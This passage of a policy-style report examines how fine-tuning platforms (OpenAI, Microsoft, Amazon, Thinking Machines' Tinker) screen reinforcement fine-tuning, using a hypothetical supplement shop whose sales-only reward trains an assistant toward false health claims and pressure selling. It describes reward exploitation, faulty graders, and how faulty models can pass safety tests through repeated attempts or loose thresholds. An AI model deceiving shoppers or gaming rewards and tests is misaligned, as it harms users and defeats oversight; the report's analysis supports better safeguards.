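OpenAI told customers that the method suited clear tasks with verifiable answers. If two careful people often disagreed about the right answer, the task was too fuzzy. Early users had trained models to write working code, extract facts from documents and apply complicated rules, for example in tax analysis. Selling supplements is a different kind of task, because a reply can lead to a sale without being correct. A customer who followed OpenAI's advice would be less likely to train a manipulative sales model. However, OpenAI gave it as advice on getting good results, and its guides don't describe rejecting jobs because the task is too fuzzy.

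### Screening the training and test data

The automated screening began when the customer started a job and covered the training file (up to 50,000 examples) and the test file (up to 1,000). Once a file had passed, the customer could use it again without delay. The shop could therefore have run its first job with a grader that rewarded accuracy, then used the same file in a second job with a grader that rewarded only sales.

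Data screening is also weaker in reinforcement fine-tuning than in training on example answers. When a customer supplies example answers, the bad ones are in the file and the platform may find them. The election job that OpenAI refused from El and Zou used example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the file contains questions and perhaps some reference material for the grader. Microsoft, which offers the same method, requires the last message in each example to come from the user. The model writes its answers during training, after the screening. The shop's file would have contained questions such as whether herbal capsules help with high blood pressure, which no reasonable filter would flag.

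### Testing the finished model in 13 categories

After training, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour in 13 categories. Three cover hatred and threats, two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content, including one specifically about minors. Others cover violence, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, and two grades of sensitive data. The last is "advice", which OpenAI defines only as advice or guidance that violates its policies.

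Each category had its own threshold for the number of evaluated examples that could fail. If a model exceeded a threshold, OpenAI blocked it from deployment and told the customer which categories were responsible. The customer could then retrain the model and try again, and OpenAI suggested using the results to decide which categories to work on. This feedback helps an honest customer, but brief corrective training may only keep the fault from showing up on the standard questions.

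If a customer paused a job, OpenAI saved a snapshot of the model and put it through the normal safety screening before the customer could use it. Without this rule, a customer could have paused just before training ended and used an untested model.

OpenAI also saved other versions during training and kept the three with the highest average reward from the customer's own grader on the test questions. With a sales-only grader, the shop would have ended up with the three versions with the highest predicted sales, even if an earlier version had been more honest. If the shop had combined a sales grader with an accuracy grader, it could at least have followed the two separately, because OpenAI reported the average for each. The shop could then have seen accuracy fall even while the total score was rising.

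### What the categories would miss at the shop

Most of the 13 categories have nothing to do with selling supplements. The table lists some things the shop's assistant might do, each with the closest category.

| What the assistant does | Closest category | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that capsules can replace blood-pressure tablets | Advice | Depends on OpenAI's policies and on whether the test includes questions about medicines |
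| Urges a shopper to starve while taking slimming pills | Self-harm instructions, which include encouragement of eating disorders | Could fail, if the test includes questions about dieting |
| Answers a question about evidence by saying that many buyers feel better | Perhaps advice | Probably passes |
| Invents a deadline for a discount and keeps pressing after the shopper has said no | None | Passes |
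| Recommends the most expensive product when a cheap one would do | None | Passes |

The false claim about tablets is the most dangerous of these. OpenAI might have caught it, but only with a policy against such advice, a test question that prompted the claim, and enough failures to cross the threshold. The category for illicit content would not have helped, even if the claim broke consumer law, because that category covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, not misleading statements by the assistant itself.

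Pressure selling is harder to test for, because the harm often depends on facts outside the text. For example, "This offer ends tonight" is deceptive if it is false, but otherwise it is useful information. A polite recommendation can still be bad for a shopper who has mentioned a medicine that the product interferes with. To judge such answers, a tester needs the shop's prices, its product information and some knowledge of health.

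OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem by telling customers to run their own evaluations for their own uses. That division of work is defensible, because a platform that serves many trades can't be an expert in all of them, and a standard test is still useful for finding models that have gone badly wrong in general. But it leaves the missing test, for false health claims, to the customer that chose to reward only sales. A shop careful enough to run that test would probably have included accuracy in the reward.

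OpenAI could have gone further without asking the shop for anything new. At intervals during each job, its system saved the test questions, the model's answers and the grader's scores for the customer to inspect, so OpenAI already had the assistant's answers to real shoppers' questions. It could have had another model check a sample of those answers for false medical claims. This would have produced some false alarms, and OpenAI would have needed the right to use customers' data this way, but the test would have resembled the assistant's actual work much more closely than a standard set of questions does.

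### How much a clean result proves

A test on the right subject can still miss a rare fault. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of conversations about medicines. The platform tests it with 100 independent questions of this kind and blocks it if even one answer is dangerous. The chance that all 100 answers are harmless is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An assistant that gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of conversations about medicines would pass a 100-question test more than a third of the time, and would then give about 1,000 dangerous answers in every 100,000 such conversations. The platform would need to ask 299 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. A perfect result on 100 questions is weak reassurance, because even a model that fails 3 per cent of the time would still get one about once in 20 attempts.

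OpenAI's rule was looser than this because it blocked a model only if "too many" examples failed. The next table compares a rule that allows no failures with a hypothetical one that allows failures on up to 2 per cent of questions.

| Relevant test questions | Chance of passing if no failures are allowed | Chance of passing if up to 2% may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 92% |
| 300 | 5% | 97% |
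| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | More than 99% |

*Chances for a model that gives a dangerous answer to 1 per cent of relevant questions.*

A larger test makes the faulty assistant much less likely to pass under the strict rule but more likely to pass under the looser one. Its true failure rate is below the looser limit, and a larger test measures that rate more precisely. A platform decides how many harmful answers it will accept when it chooses a threshold. One bad answer in a hundred may be tolerable if it is a rude remark, but not if it tells somebody to stop taking heart medicine.

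Only relevant questions count towards the size of the test. If five questions out of several hundred concerned medicines, an assistant that answered 10 per cent of such questions dangerously would still answer all five safely 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). This assumes that the questions are independent, and the platform learns less from five rewordings of one question than from five different ones. Some faults appear only after a particular cue, and OpenAI's checks evidently did not stop Dubiński and colleagues from training and using their fish-recipe model.

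Repeated attempts make a faulty model more likely to pass. If the shop submitted three equally faulty versions, and each was tested on 100 fresh questions under the strict rule, at least one would pass about 75 per cent of the time. The shop might do this in good faith, making a small change after each failure and taking the eventual pass as proof that the change had worked.

OpenAI's guide does not give its thresholds or the number of questions in each category. OpenAI may withhold these details because a customer who knew them could train a model to pass. But without the details, neither the shop nor a regulator can judge how reliable a pass is. A platform that kept checking after release could find rare faults more easily. With 100,000 conversations about medicines, even a small random sample of live answers would soon include some of the 1,000 dangerous ones.

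### Microsoft's checks

Customers who want to train GPT-5 at Microsoft need an invitation and have to contact their Microsoft account team, which lets Microsoft's staff ask what they plan to do before admitting them. Customers who want to train o4-mini don't need an invitation. In April, Microsoft let customers train that model from more than a dozen regions at lower prices, and added three GPT-4.1 models to the list of possible judges (Microsoft, 2026).

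Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the fullest account of the company's safeguards. Before training, Microsoft checks the data for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If it finds such content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and measures how often it produces the same kinds of content. Microsoft blocks deployment if the rate exceeds the limit it considers acceptable, which the document does not specify.

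Microsoft sets the thresholds for these checks. Customers cannot change them, and custom content filters do not affect them. The document lists no exemptions either. This prevents customers from getting a weaker test simply by asking, but it might also lead Microsoft to reject data from a business with an unusual but legitimate need, such as training a model to help moderators recognise violent threats.

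It is unclear how far this account applies to custom rewards today. The document names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but neither of the models that Microsoft now offers for reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft has probably kept the checks for its newer models, but the document doesn't confirm this. It also describes a test after training is complete but doesn't cover paused jobs, although Microsoft lets customers deploy the latest saved version from a paused job. OpenAI explicitly says that it screens such versions.

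The supplement shop's assistant would probably pass Microsoft's tests, which cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. A false claim about blood pressure doesn't fit the first three categories, and only a broad reading of self-harm would include a shopper who stops taking tablets because of bad advice. OpenAI at least had a category for advice. The simulated conversation is a promising format because a tester could play a shopper who says no and see whether the assistant keeps pushing, but Microsoft would have to look for pressure, which its four categories do not include.

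Both companies make a failed safety check fairly cheap for the customer. OpenAI charged for training time but not for safety testing, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run if the finished model fails. This is fair to customers who make honest mistakes and removes one reason to complain about strict tests. However, a Microsoft customer can also keep trying to pass the tests at almost no expense.

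Microsoft protects customers' privacy in ways that could make a later investigation harder. It runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, does not store the training data for them, and keeps only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed. If a shopper came to harm a year later, that record would show that the assistant had passed, but not how close it had come to the limit.

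### OpenAI's withdrawal

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it shut out organisations that had not used a trained model in the previous 60 days. The final cut-off is 6 January 2027.

For custom rewards, the end seems to have come earlier. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI scheduled o4-mini, the only model that its customers could train by reinforcement, to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with all versions that customers had trained. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), published four days after that date in the Brazilian outlet BIT magazine, confirmed that OpenAI had carried out the October shutdown, but it names versions of GPT-4 and o1, not o4-mini. By November, OpenAI had removed o4-mini from its list of models awaiting shutdown. Neither source states outright that o4-mini is gone, but there is little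 reason to doubt it. If the shop had trained its assistant on OpenAI's service in early 2026, the assistant would have stopped working in October, whether or not anybody had noticed its false claims.

Customers can still train some other models on example answers, but only for short-term use. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, along with the models customers have made from them. A customer who trained one on the last permitted day could use it for about a week. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity.

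OpenAI says it is closing the service because customers need it less. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. The company added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. A shop that switched to prompting could still tell an unmodified model to sell aggressively, but no sales score would change the model's parameters.

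Sawers also reports that OpenAI will add no new features during the closure, which presumably ends its plan to make it easier for customers to detect, during training, that a model is exploiting its grader. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, argues in the same article that a few customers with their own specialists and chips are training models by reinforcement more than ever, while most others now work on the prompts and tools around a model. If Voss is right, much of the training with custom rewards is moving in-house, where no outside platform tests the result.

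Microsoft does not have to follow OpenAI's timetable. In February 2026 it extended the period in which its current customers could train GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's company blog by the user davevoutila, says that hundreds of customers had used trained versions of these models. A platform can keep training and hosting a model after its developer has stopped doing so, and from then on safety depends on the platform's checks.

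## Amazon: reward code that runs in the customer's own systems

Amazon lets customers keep their graders in their own systems, whereas OpenAI required customers to hand them over in full. In one of Amazon's two services, the customer's systems can also run the training conversations and return them with scores. If the supplement shop trained its assistant on that service, Amazon's systems would hold every answer the model wrote and its score, but not necessarily the rule that produced the score.

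### Bedrock and Nova Forge

AWS launched reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock in December 2025 for "everyday developers" without deep expertise in machine learning (*Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning*, 2025). The shop fits that description. According to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*, a customer uploads up to 20,000 questions, sets up a reward, starts the job, follows its progress and deploys the model with one click.

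A customer can write the reward as code in AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on Amazon's machines whenever another program calls it. The customer can instead choose a judging model on Bedrock and write instructions for it. Bedrock automatically turns those instructions into a Lambda function, so the training job calls a function either way.

Nova Forge is a subscription service for customers who want to change Amazon's Nova models more deeply. According to *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, they can start from a partly trained version, mix Amazon's training data with their own, and use rewards that run in their own environment. Lambda stops any function after 15 minutes and, in this kind of training, handles only single answers. For longer scoring or whole conversations, Nova Forge offers "Bring Your Own Orchestration", in which the customer's program runs the conversation and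 scores it.

Amazon's Nova team has to approve each subscription, so it could ask what the customer wants to train, but AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* lists no criteria for approval. AWS shares the detailed setup instructions and data formats only with subscribers, in confidence, so outsiders can learn only the outline of how data is exchanged.

### What passes between the shop and Amazon

On Bedrock, the training job can send the shop's function the conversation, a reference answer and any extra fields the shop attached to the question, such as the profit on each product. The function returns an overall score and can add named component scores. It can also call outside services, so the score may be calculated on a computer that Amazon does not run.

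With Bring Your Own Orchestration, more of the work happens in the shop's own systems. The table shows one training conversation, based on the outline in AWS's *Reinforcement Learning*.

| Stage | Amazon's training system sends | The shop's program sends |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A request for a training conversation | Nothing |
| Each turn | The model's next reply | The conversation so far, with a request for a reply |
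| Scoring | Nothing | Nothing, because the shop's program calls the reward itself |
| End | Nothing | The finished conversation and its score |
| Update | Nothing, because Amazon's system adjusts the model's parameters | Nothing |

Amazon's system still receives the conversations when the reward is private, because it needs the full text of every answer to update the model. The shop can keep the scoring code and the program that plays the shopper on its own systems. That program matters as much as the scoring code. If the simulated shopper buys whenever the assistant promises a cure, and the reward counts purchases, training will favour promises of cures even though the scoring code contains nothing about health.

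### Why customers want a private reward

Some reward code relies on systems too large for a customer to hand over to the platform. On the product page *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, AWS lists physics simulators, internal code-checking systems, and a company's own robotics tests as examples. Cosine AI, which makes software agents, says on the same page that it helped design the remote interface so that a model could learn with Cosine's internal tools. None of these systems would have fit in the small Python file that OpenAI accepted.

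Others are secret or confidential. A drug company's reward might contain unpublished laboratory results, and a hospital's might draw on patient records that it is not allowed to share. The supplement shop has a commercial reason to keep its sales predictor private, because the predictor records which phrases persuade its shoppers to buy, and Amazon sells supplements too.

These are good reasons not to show Amazon the code, but Amazon could still test how the shop's Lambda function scores a false cure, which would reveal little about how the function works. The same test is harder with Bring Your Own Orchestration, because something would have to stand in for the model through an entire conversation.

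### What a score conceals

Amazon's training logs for Nova include the average, highest and lowest reward at each step. For the shop's four answers about blood pressure, the average is 0.5, the highest is 0.9 (for the false claim) and the lowest is 0.1 (for the advice to see a doctor).

Suppose a more careful shop rewards accuracy and reverses the scores for the same four answers, giving 0.1 to the false claim and 0.9 to the advice to see a doctor. Its log would contain the same three numbers. The average would rise in both runs as each model learned what its shop rewarded, and nobody could tell from the curves which assistant was learning to talk people out of taking their medicine.

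Someone who read the answers alongside their scores could quickly tell the two cases apart, and Amazon's systems hold both the answers and the scores. The component scores are less helpful because the customer names them. The shop could label its sales forecast "accuracy", and nothing in the published format would reveal it.

An honest customer can also be wrong about its own reward. Maria Masood, Nick Biso and Laurent Mombaerts of AWS describe an example in *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge*, a post republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE. They trained Nova 2 Lite on 500 programming tasks with vague instructions. The reward had four parts, including one for code that passed hidden tests, which carried the most weight, and one for asking a question before writing any code. The share of conversations in which the model asked a question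 rose from about 34 to 96 per cent, but its code barely improved. The scorer for correct code had returned the same value every time, so the model learned nothing from it. The overall curves still looked healthy because of the other parts of the reward.

The same fault would undo the supplement shop's remedy. If the shop gave accuracy half the weight but its accuracy grader returned 0.5 for every answer, the differences between the total scores and the scores' standard deviation would both be half as large as with sales alone. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation would then bring the false claim's advantage back to +1.37, the same as when the shop rewarded only sales.

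Masood and two AWS colleagues advise customers to track how much each reward component varies within a group of answers, and to read conversations sorted by the component they are checking. Amazon could automate the first check for any customer that reports component scores, but the three leave it to the customer and tell readers that "the responsibility for getting it right is yours".

### What Amazon says it inspects

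*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS "may use" automated systems to find violations of its terms or a model developer's terms. It describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", a security design meant to keep Amazon staff from accessing customers' data, with a few exceptions. AWS may store and review suspected images of child sexual abuse. It also keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, except for some eligible customers' traffic, and its staff may read what the automated systems flag. Nova is not among the models with special rules, but the Anthropic exception shows that Amazon can arrange human review on Bedrock when it decides that a model needs it.

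AWS has a separate policy, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, for Nova Forge models that run on SageMaker, Amazon's wider machine-learning service. Automated classifiers may check users' prompts and the model's answers, but no person reads the text and SageMaker does not store it. If the classifiers find a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain and may suspend a customer that doesn't respond or comply.

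Both policies cover how models are used. AWS's public pages don't mention reviewing reward code, comparing the answers with the scores they receive, or reading training conversations. Amazon may do more than it publishes, but its ability to access the data isn't evidence that anyone looks at it.

The classifiers might catch the shop's assistant once it was talking to real shoppers. Amazon's guidelines for its first Nova models, in *Responsible use*, cover misinformation that endangers human health, which surely includes a claim that capsules can replace blood-pressure tablets. However, AWS's only examples of what the SageMaker classifiers detect are child abuse material and content that incites violence.

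If AWS did report a problem on Bedrock, the shop would do most of the investigating. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* asks customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, look for the cause, fix it and report back. AWS supplies a small sample of identifiers for the suspect prompts. But Bedrock logs conversations only if the customer turns logging on, so a shop that hadn't might have little to examine. The shop could also have used Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that blocks topics the customer chooses, to bar all advice about stopping medicines.

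Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, AWS doesn't describe a safety test that a custom model must pass before use. On Bedrock, customers can compare the new model's answers with the original's before deploying it. Nova Forge offers benchmarks for whether a model rejects harmful or incorrect content, but they are optional, so a shop happy with its sales figures could skip them. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, AWS makes customers responsible for testing their applications and deciding whether the results are good enough.

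### Mixing in Amazon's safety data

Nova Forge's main protection during training is data mixing, which adds examples from Amazon's collection to the customer's data. AWS says this helps preserve the model's general skills and "safety benefits". One category of Amazon's data covers safety and ethics.

In AWS's sample settings for Nova 2, half of all examples come from the customer and half from Amazon. Safety examples, including those with written reasoning, make up only 1.5 per cent of Amazon's half, or 75 in every 10,000 examples overall. Customers can change the percentages, and if they list their own, any category they leave out drops to zero. AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* gives an example with 30 per cent code and 70 per cent mathematics, so a customer who copied it would get no safety data.

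The published evidence for mixing Amazon's data with the customer's is about general knowledge. *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) summarises an AWS experiment that trained Nova 2 Lite to sort customer feedback into 1,420 categories. With the customer's data alone, the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 0.75 to 0.47. When a quarter of the data came from Amazon, it fell only to 0.74, but sorting improved by 12 points instead of 17. A model that keeps its general knowledge this way could still become less careful about medicines.

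Mixing may not take place during reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the shop's reward. AWS's product page describes mixing only for the earlier stages of training and for training on example answers. The confidential documents may add to this. If they don't, the shop could train the model on safety examples first and then weaken their effect by training it with a sales reward.

### Who can loosen the safety settings

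By default, Amazon also moderates a Nova model's answers while people are using it. Some businesses need looser rules. A company that moderates online forums, for instance, needs a model that will process insults and threats. In October 2025, AWS began letting customers with "approved business use cases" adjust the moderation in four areas:

- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
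- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, which covers bias and cultural matters
- security, which covers cybercrime and malware.

A customer applies through its AWS account manager. AWS doesn't publish the conditions for approval or say whether it later checks that the customer is keeping to the approved use. A customer can loosen the rules on security alone, on the other three areas together, or on all four, so a publisher that only wanted its characters to swear would also get looser rules on weapons.

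| Protection | Who can weaken it | Published approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in the training data | Any Nova Forge subscriber | None beyond the subscription |
| A starting model with safety training | Any Nova Forge subscriber, by choosing an earlier version | None beyond the subscription |
| Moderation in the four areas | Approved customers | Request through the account manager |
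| Controls to protect children and privacy | No customer | Not available |

AWS advises customers with loosened moderation to start from a version of Nova without safety training, and to consider changing the share of safety examples. This advice makes sense for a forum moderator, whose model would otherwise keep refusing to do its job. But it removes a protection that may matter if the customer's reward is faulty. Wang and colleagues found that a bad reward did more damage to a version of o3-mini without safety training than to one with it.

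AWS offers loosened moderation only for the first-generation Nova Lite and Nova Pro, and its *Nova Forge SDK* lists reinforcement fine-tuning only for Nova 2 Lite. Going by the public pages, a customer therefore cannot yet combine the two. But preference tuning works on the first-generation models, so an approved customer could apparently train one of them on its own pairs of answers and run it with looser moderation.

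The shop would not need any of these exceptions, because a false claim about capsules fits none of the four areas well and the shop's assistant could make the claim politely under the default settings.

Amazon's strongest remaining power is to cut off a model that is already in use. AWS documents no way to export a custom Nova model, according to the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, so a suspended shop could not simply move its assistant elsewhere. But on 1 December, Amazon (2026) released a model called Ergo with open weights. Customers can have AWS train Ergo, or they can download it and then train and run it on their own hardware, where Amazon can neither monitor it nor switch it off.

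## Services that train open-weight models

Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker, like those of Amazon's Ergo, can usually take a trained model with them. Tinker trains mostly open-weight models made by other companies, and it leaves nearly every training decision to the customer. If the supplement shop trained its assistant there, the shop would run the reward itself, and the base model's developer might never hear of it.

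### Tinker and its competitors in late 2026

Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and Thinking Machines ended its waiting list at the same time. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed models from Nvidia, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Qwen, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, ranging from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The company also became a base-model developer in July 2026, when it released *Inkling* (Thinking Machines, 2026), an open-weight model that customers can train on Tinker.

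Training a small model is cheap. Suppose the shop trains the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 400 questions, with eight answers to each, and goes through the questions ten times. If a question takes 100 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and an answer takes 300, the run costs about $27 at the November prices. A platform that earns $27 from a customer can hardly pay someone to interview them first, so most of its checks would have to be automatic.

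Fireworks AI has moved towards the same kind of service. It used to offer a managed version of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which it registered the customer's grader on its own system and could presumably have inspected it. It has since removed that version, along with the graders, and tells customers that their own code now computes the reward. Customers can download their models with a single command, according to Fireworks AI's *firectl model download*. Together AI also lets customers download the models they have trained, according to its *Download model*.

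### How Tinker divides the work

On Tinker, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines carries out the heavy calculation on its own processors. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* promises customers "full control over the training loop". For the shop, one round would go like this:

1. The shop's program sends the question about blood pressure and asks for four answers.
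2. Tinker runs the model and returns the answers, with the probability that the model gave each token.
3. The shop's program scores the answers and turns the scores into advantages.
4. The program sends the answers back with the advantages, and Tinker works out how to adjust the model.
5. The program tells Tinker to apply the adjustment.

In the simplest of Tinker's reinforcement learning methods, the adjustment increases this sum over all the tokens in an answer:

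Σ (*p* / *q*) × advantage

*q* is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote the answer, and *p* is the probability the model in training gives it now. The formula uses advantages rather than rewards. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* specifies that, for this method, the server accepts three lists (the tokens, their earlier probabilities and the advantages) and rejects anything else. The shop's scores and the rule that produced them therefore stay on the shop's computer.

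With the company's usual recipe, which only subtracts the group's mean score, Tinker would receive +0.4 for the claim that capsules can replace the tablets and −0.4 for the advice to see a doctor. When looking for problems, Thinking Machines could use these numbers to find the answers a customer is reinforcing most strongly, without knowing anything about the reward.

Thinking Machines could not test a customer's reward function by giving it an answer that recommends a false cure, as Amazon could with a customer's Lambda function, because Tinker never calls the reward function. Customers can also replace the standard formula with their own, and then there may be no advantages to inspect. Thinking Machines could test the reward directly if a customer followed its *Tutorial 407*, which trains a reward model on Tinker before using it to train the assistant. The reward model would then be on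 Thinking Machines' own machines, and the company could run it on any answer.

A reward function can run even if it is very crude. Thinking Machines' *Get Started* includes a beginner's example in which the model has to add 2 and 3, and any answer containing the character 5 gets full marks, so "25" would pass. This is harmless in a tutorial, but a shop's first attempt at scoring sales talk could easily be just as crude.

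### What Thinking Machines checks

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor what customers do and upload, by automated or human review. The company can also immediately suspend customers who break its rules. Neither the terms nor Tinker's guides describe vetting customers' plans, screening training data or testing the finished model for safety, though the company may do some of this without publishing it. It asks customers who want to run Inkling models in production on its newer hosting service to join a waiting list and describe their use, but the questions about volume and speed suggest that its main concern is capacity.

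Thinking Machines has described its tests of its own base models in much more detail. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company ran internal tests on Inkling before releasing it and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, Handshake AI, examined conversations with vulnerable users, including some about suicide and eating disorders. Thinking Machines also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because it expected others to remove the model's refusals. Those versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models.

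These tests are good evidence about whether releasing Inkling made catastrophic misuse easier, but they can't show how Inkling would respond to a shopper's question about blood pressure after being trained on sales. Thinking Machines leaves that to the customer. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends that downstream developers test the model for their own use, add filters and monitoring, and keep it out of medical decisions unless they have validated it for medical use and have people overseeing it.

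Thinking Machines could automatically check the shop's training run for well under a dollar, at the prices it charges customers. The run produces 32,000 answers, and the company's own Inkling 2 Small could read one in twenty of them, along with the questions, and flag dangerous medical claims. The company's terms already allow automated review. The harder problems are false alarms, customers' objections to having their data read, and deciding what to do about a flag. A customer could deliberately evade the check, but the shop has no reason to try because it doesn't know that anything is wrong.

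### When the developer is another company

If the shop trains a Qwen model on Tinker, the model's developer takes no part in the training. The developer offers the weights under a licence, and Thinking Machines states that such licences bind only the developer and the customer. This arrangement does not require anyone to tell the developer that the training took place.

The safety checks on a customer's training can depend on which company runs it. When customers trained GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service, OpenAI screened their data and tested the resulting models in 13 categories. OpenAI has also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which customers can train on Tinker without going through OpenAI's screening or tests. OpenAI's only safeguards are then the ones it applied before release, such as safety training, and a bad reward may weaken those.

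Thinking Machines is both developer and platform for Inkling, so it knows the model's weaknesses from its own tests and also handles the customer's training. For a Qwen model, it must rely largely on what the developer has published. Other companies' models may also have influenced the model being trained. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. If Inkling had learned an unwanted behavior from that data, a customer that trained Inkling would have no obvious way to trace the behavior to its source.

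### After the download

Tinker doesn't change the base model's own parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* gives the formula for combining the two:

merged weights = base weights + (*B* × *A*) × (alpha / rank)

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers, the rank is their width, and alpha is a setting for the adapter's strength. For a block of the model with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 numbers, while the block itself has nearly 17 million. The customer can download the adapter, merge it into a copy of the base model, and run the merged model without Tinker. Thinking Machines also provides a command that lets the customer upload the adapter to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and make it public.

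Suppose the shop downloads its assistant and pays a separate company to host it. Several firms now each hold a part of the story.

| Firm | What it can see | What it can do about dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, the base-model developer | Nothing, unless somebody reports the problem | Enforce its licence, if the licence covers the misuse |
| Thinking Machines, the training platform | The training questions, the answers and usually their advantages | Close the shop's account, which leaves the assistant running |
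| The hosting company | Live conversations, if it looks at them | Take the assistant offline |
| The shop | All of this | Withdraw or retrain the assistant |

The hosting company can switch the assistant off but knows nothing about the reward used to train it. Thinking Machines could have seen what the training was reinforcing, but it can no longer stop the assistant from running. If the shop ran the assistant on its own machines, no outside company could switch it off. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to Inkling's weights, and modified versions of them, wherever they are used, and it prohibits false claims about public health. But a company that cannot see a model in use will learn of a breach only if somebody reports it.

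Downloading also benefits customers. When Tinker withdrew its Llama models in June 2026, customers who had already downloaded their adapters could keep using them. A shop that had trained its assistant at OpenAI would have lost it in October. Unfortunately, customers can also keep using a faulty assistant they have downloaded, whatever the platform decides.

A platform that controls the base model can prevent customers from downloading the models they train. Thinking Machines did this in November 2026, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Customers could train the new model on Tinker immediately but could not download the results until the company released the weights, which it intended to do the following week, after outside safety tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues for such an intermediate stage because the provider "can monitor usage, maintain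 guardrails, and revoke access", whereas nobody can reverse a release. The company was concerned about weapons and cyberattacks, but the same powers would help with a sales assistant that gives bad medical advice. Withholding the adapter would be much less effective for a Qwen model, whose weights are already public, because the customer could train another elsewhere.

### Can customers simply go elsewhere?

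One argument against putting any duties on platforms is that customers can avoid them by training models on their own. On this view, if a platform started to test customers' models or question their rewards, customers who objected would rent processors and train the same open-weight model themselves, so the platform would lose business and the public would be no safer.

Moving to another hosted service is easy. Fireworks AI accepts training data in Tinker's format, and Baseten's commands are very similar to Tinker's. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to run Tinker-style code on a server set up with a different toolkit. If only one platform adopted strict checks, it could therefore quickly lose customers to a laxer one. This is a good reason to doubt that voluntary safeguards will last, but a poor argument against a duty that applies to every hosted service.

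Training without such a service is harder because the customer has to manage memory, spread the work across processors and recover when one fails. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* attributes most of the engineering difficulty to these tasks. Large models also need a lot of hardware. Just running the full version of Inkling takes about 2 terabytes of memory on specialised processors, and a compressed version takes 600 gigabytes.

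The shop, however, doesn't need a large model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single good graphics card. El and Zou found increases in deceptive marketing with models only twice that size.

Training a model also requires less and less skill. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training recipes and corrected its own mistakes, in 4 hours and 17 minutes and for $426. The company said that the smaller model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15 per cent. Customers normally do most of these tasks on Tinker, so the demonstration doesn't prove that an AI model can also do the platform's share of the work. But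 a business with no machine-learning staff can probably get much further alone than it could a year or two ago.

No one seems to have directly measured how many customers would leave a stricter service, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Customers pay for Tinker even though they could download most of its models for free, so the convenience must be worth something to them. But Laurie Voss thinks reinforcement learning is now mainly for firms with their own specialists and chips, which suggests that many of the remaining customers could manage without a service. Fireworks kept only the version that requires customers to write their own code, which fits that view.

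Checking customers' rewards is useful even if some customers leave to train the same open-weight model elsewhere. Suppose 100 customers bring bad rewards and a platform's check catches 60 of them. If 20 of those 60 train the model elsewhere, the check has still stopped 40. It would achieve nothing only if all 60 left. This calculation omits customers with sound rewards who leave because the checks are a nuisance, and who then lose any other protection the platform gave them. A check that runs in the background and interrupts only when it finds a problem should drive away fewer of these customers than a long questionnaire would.

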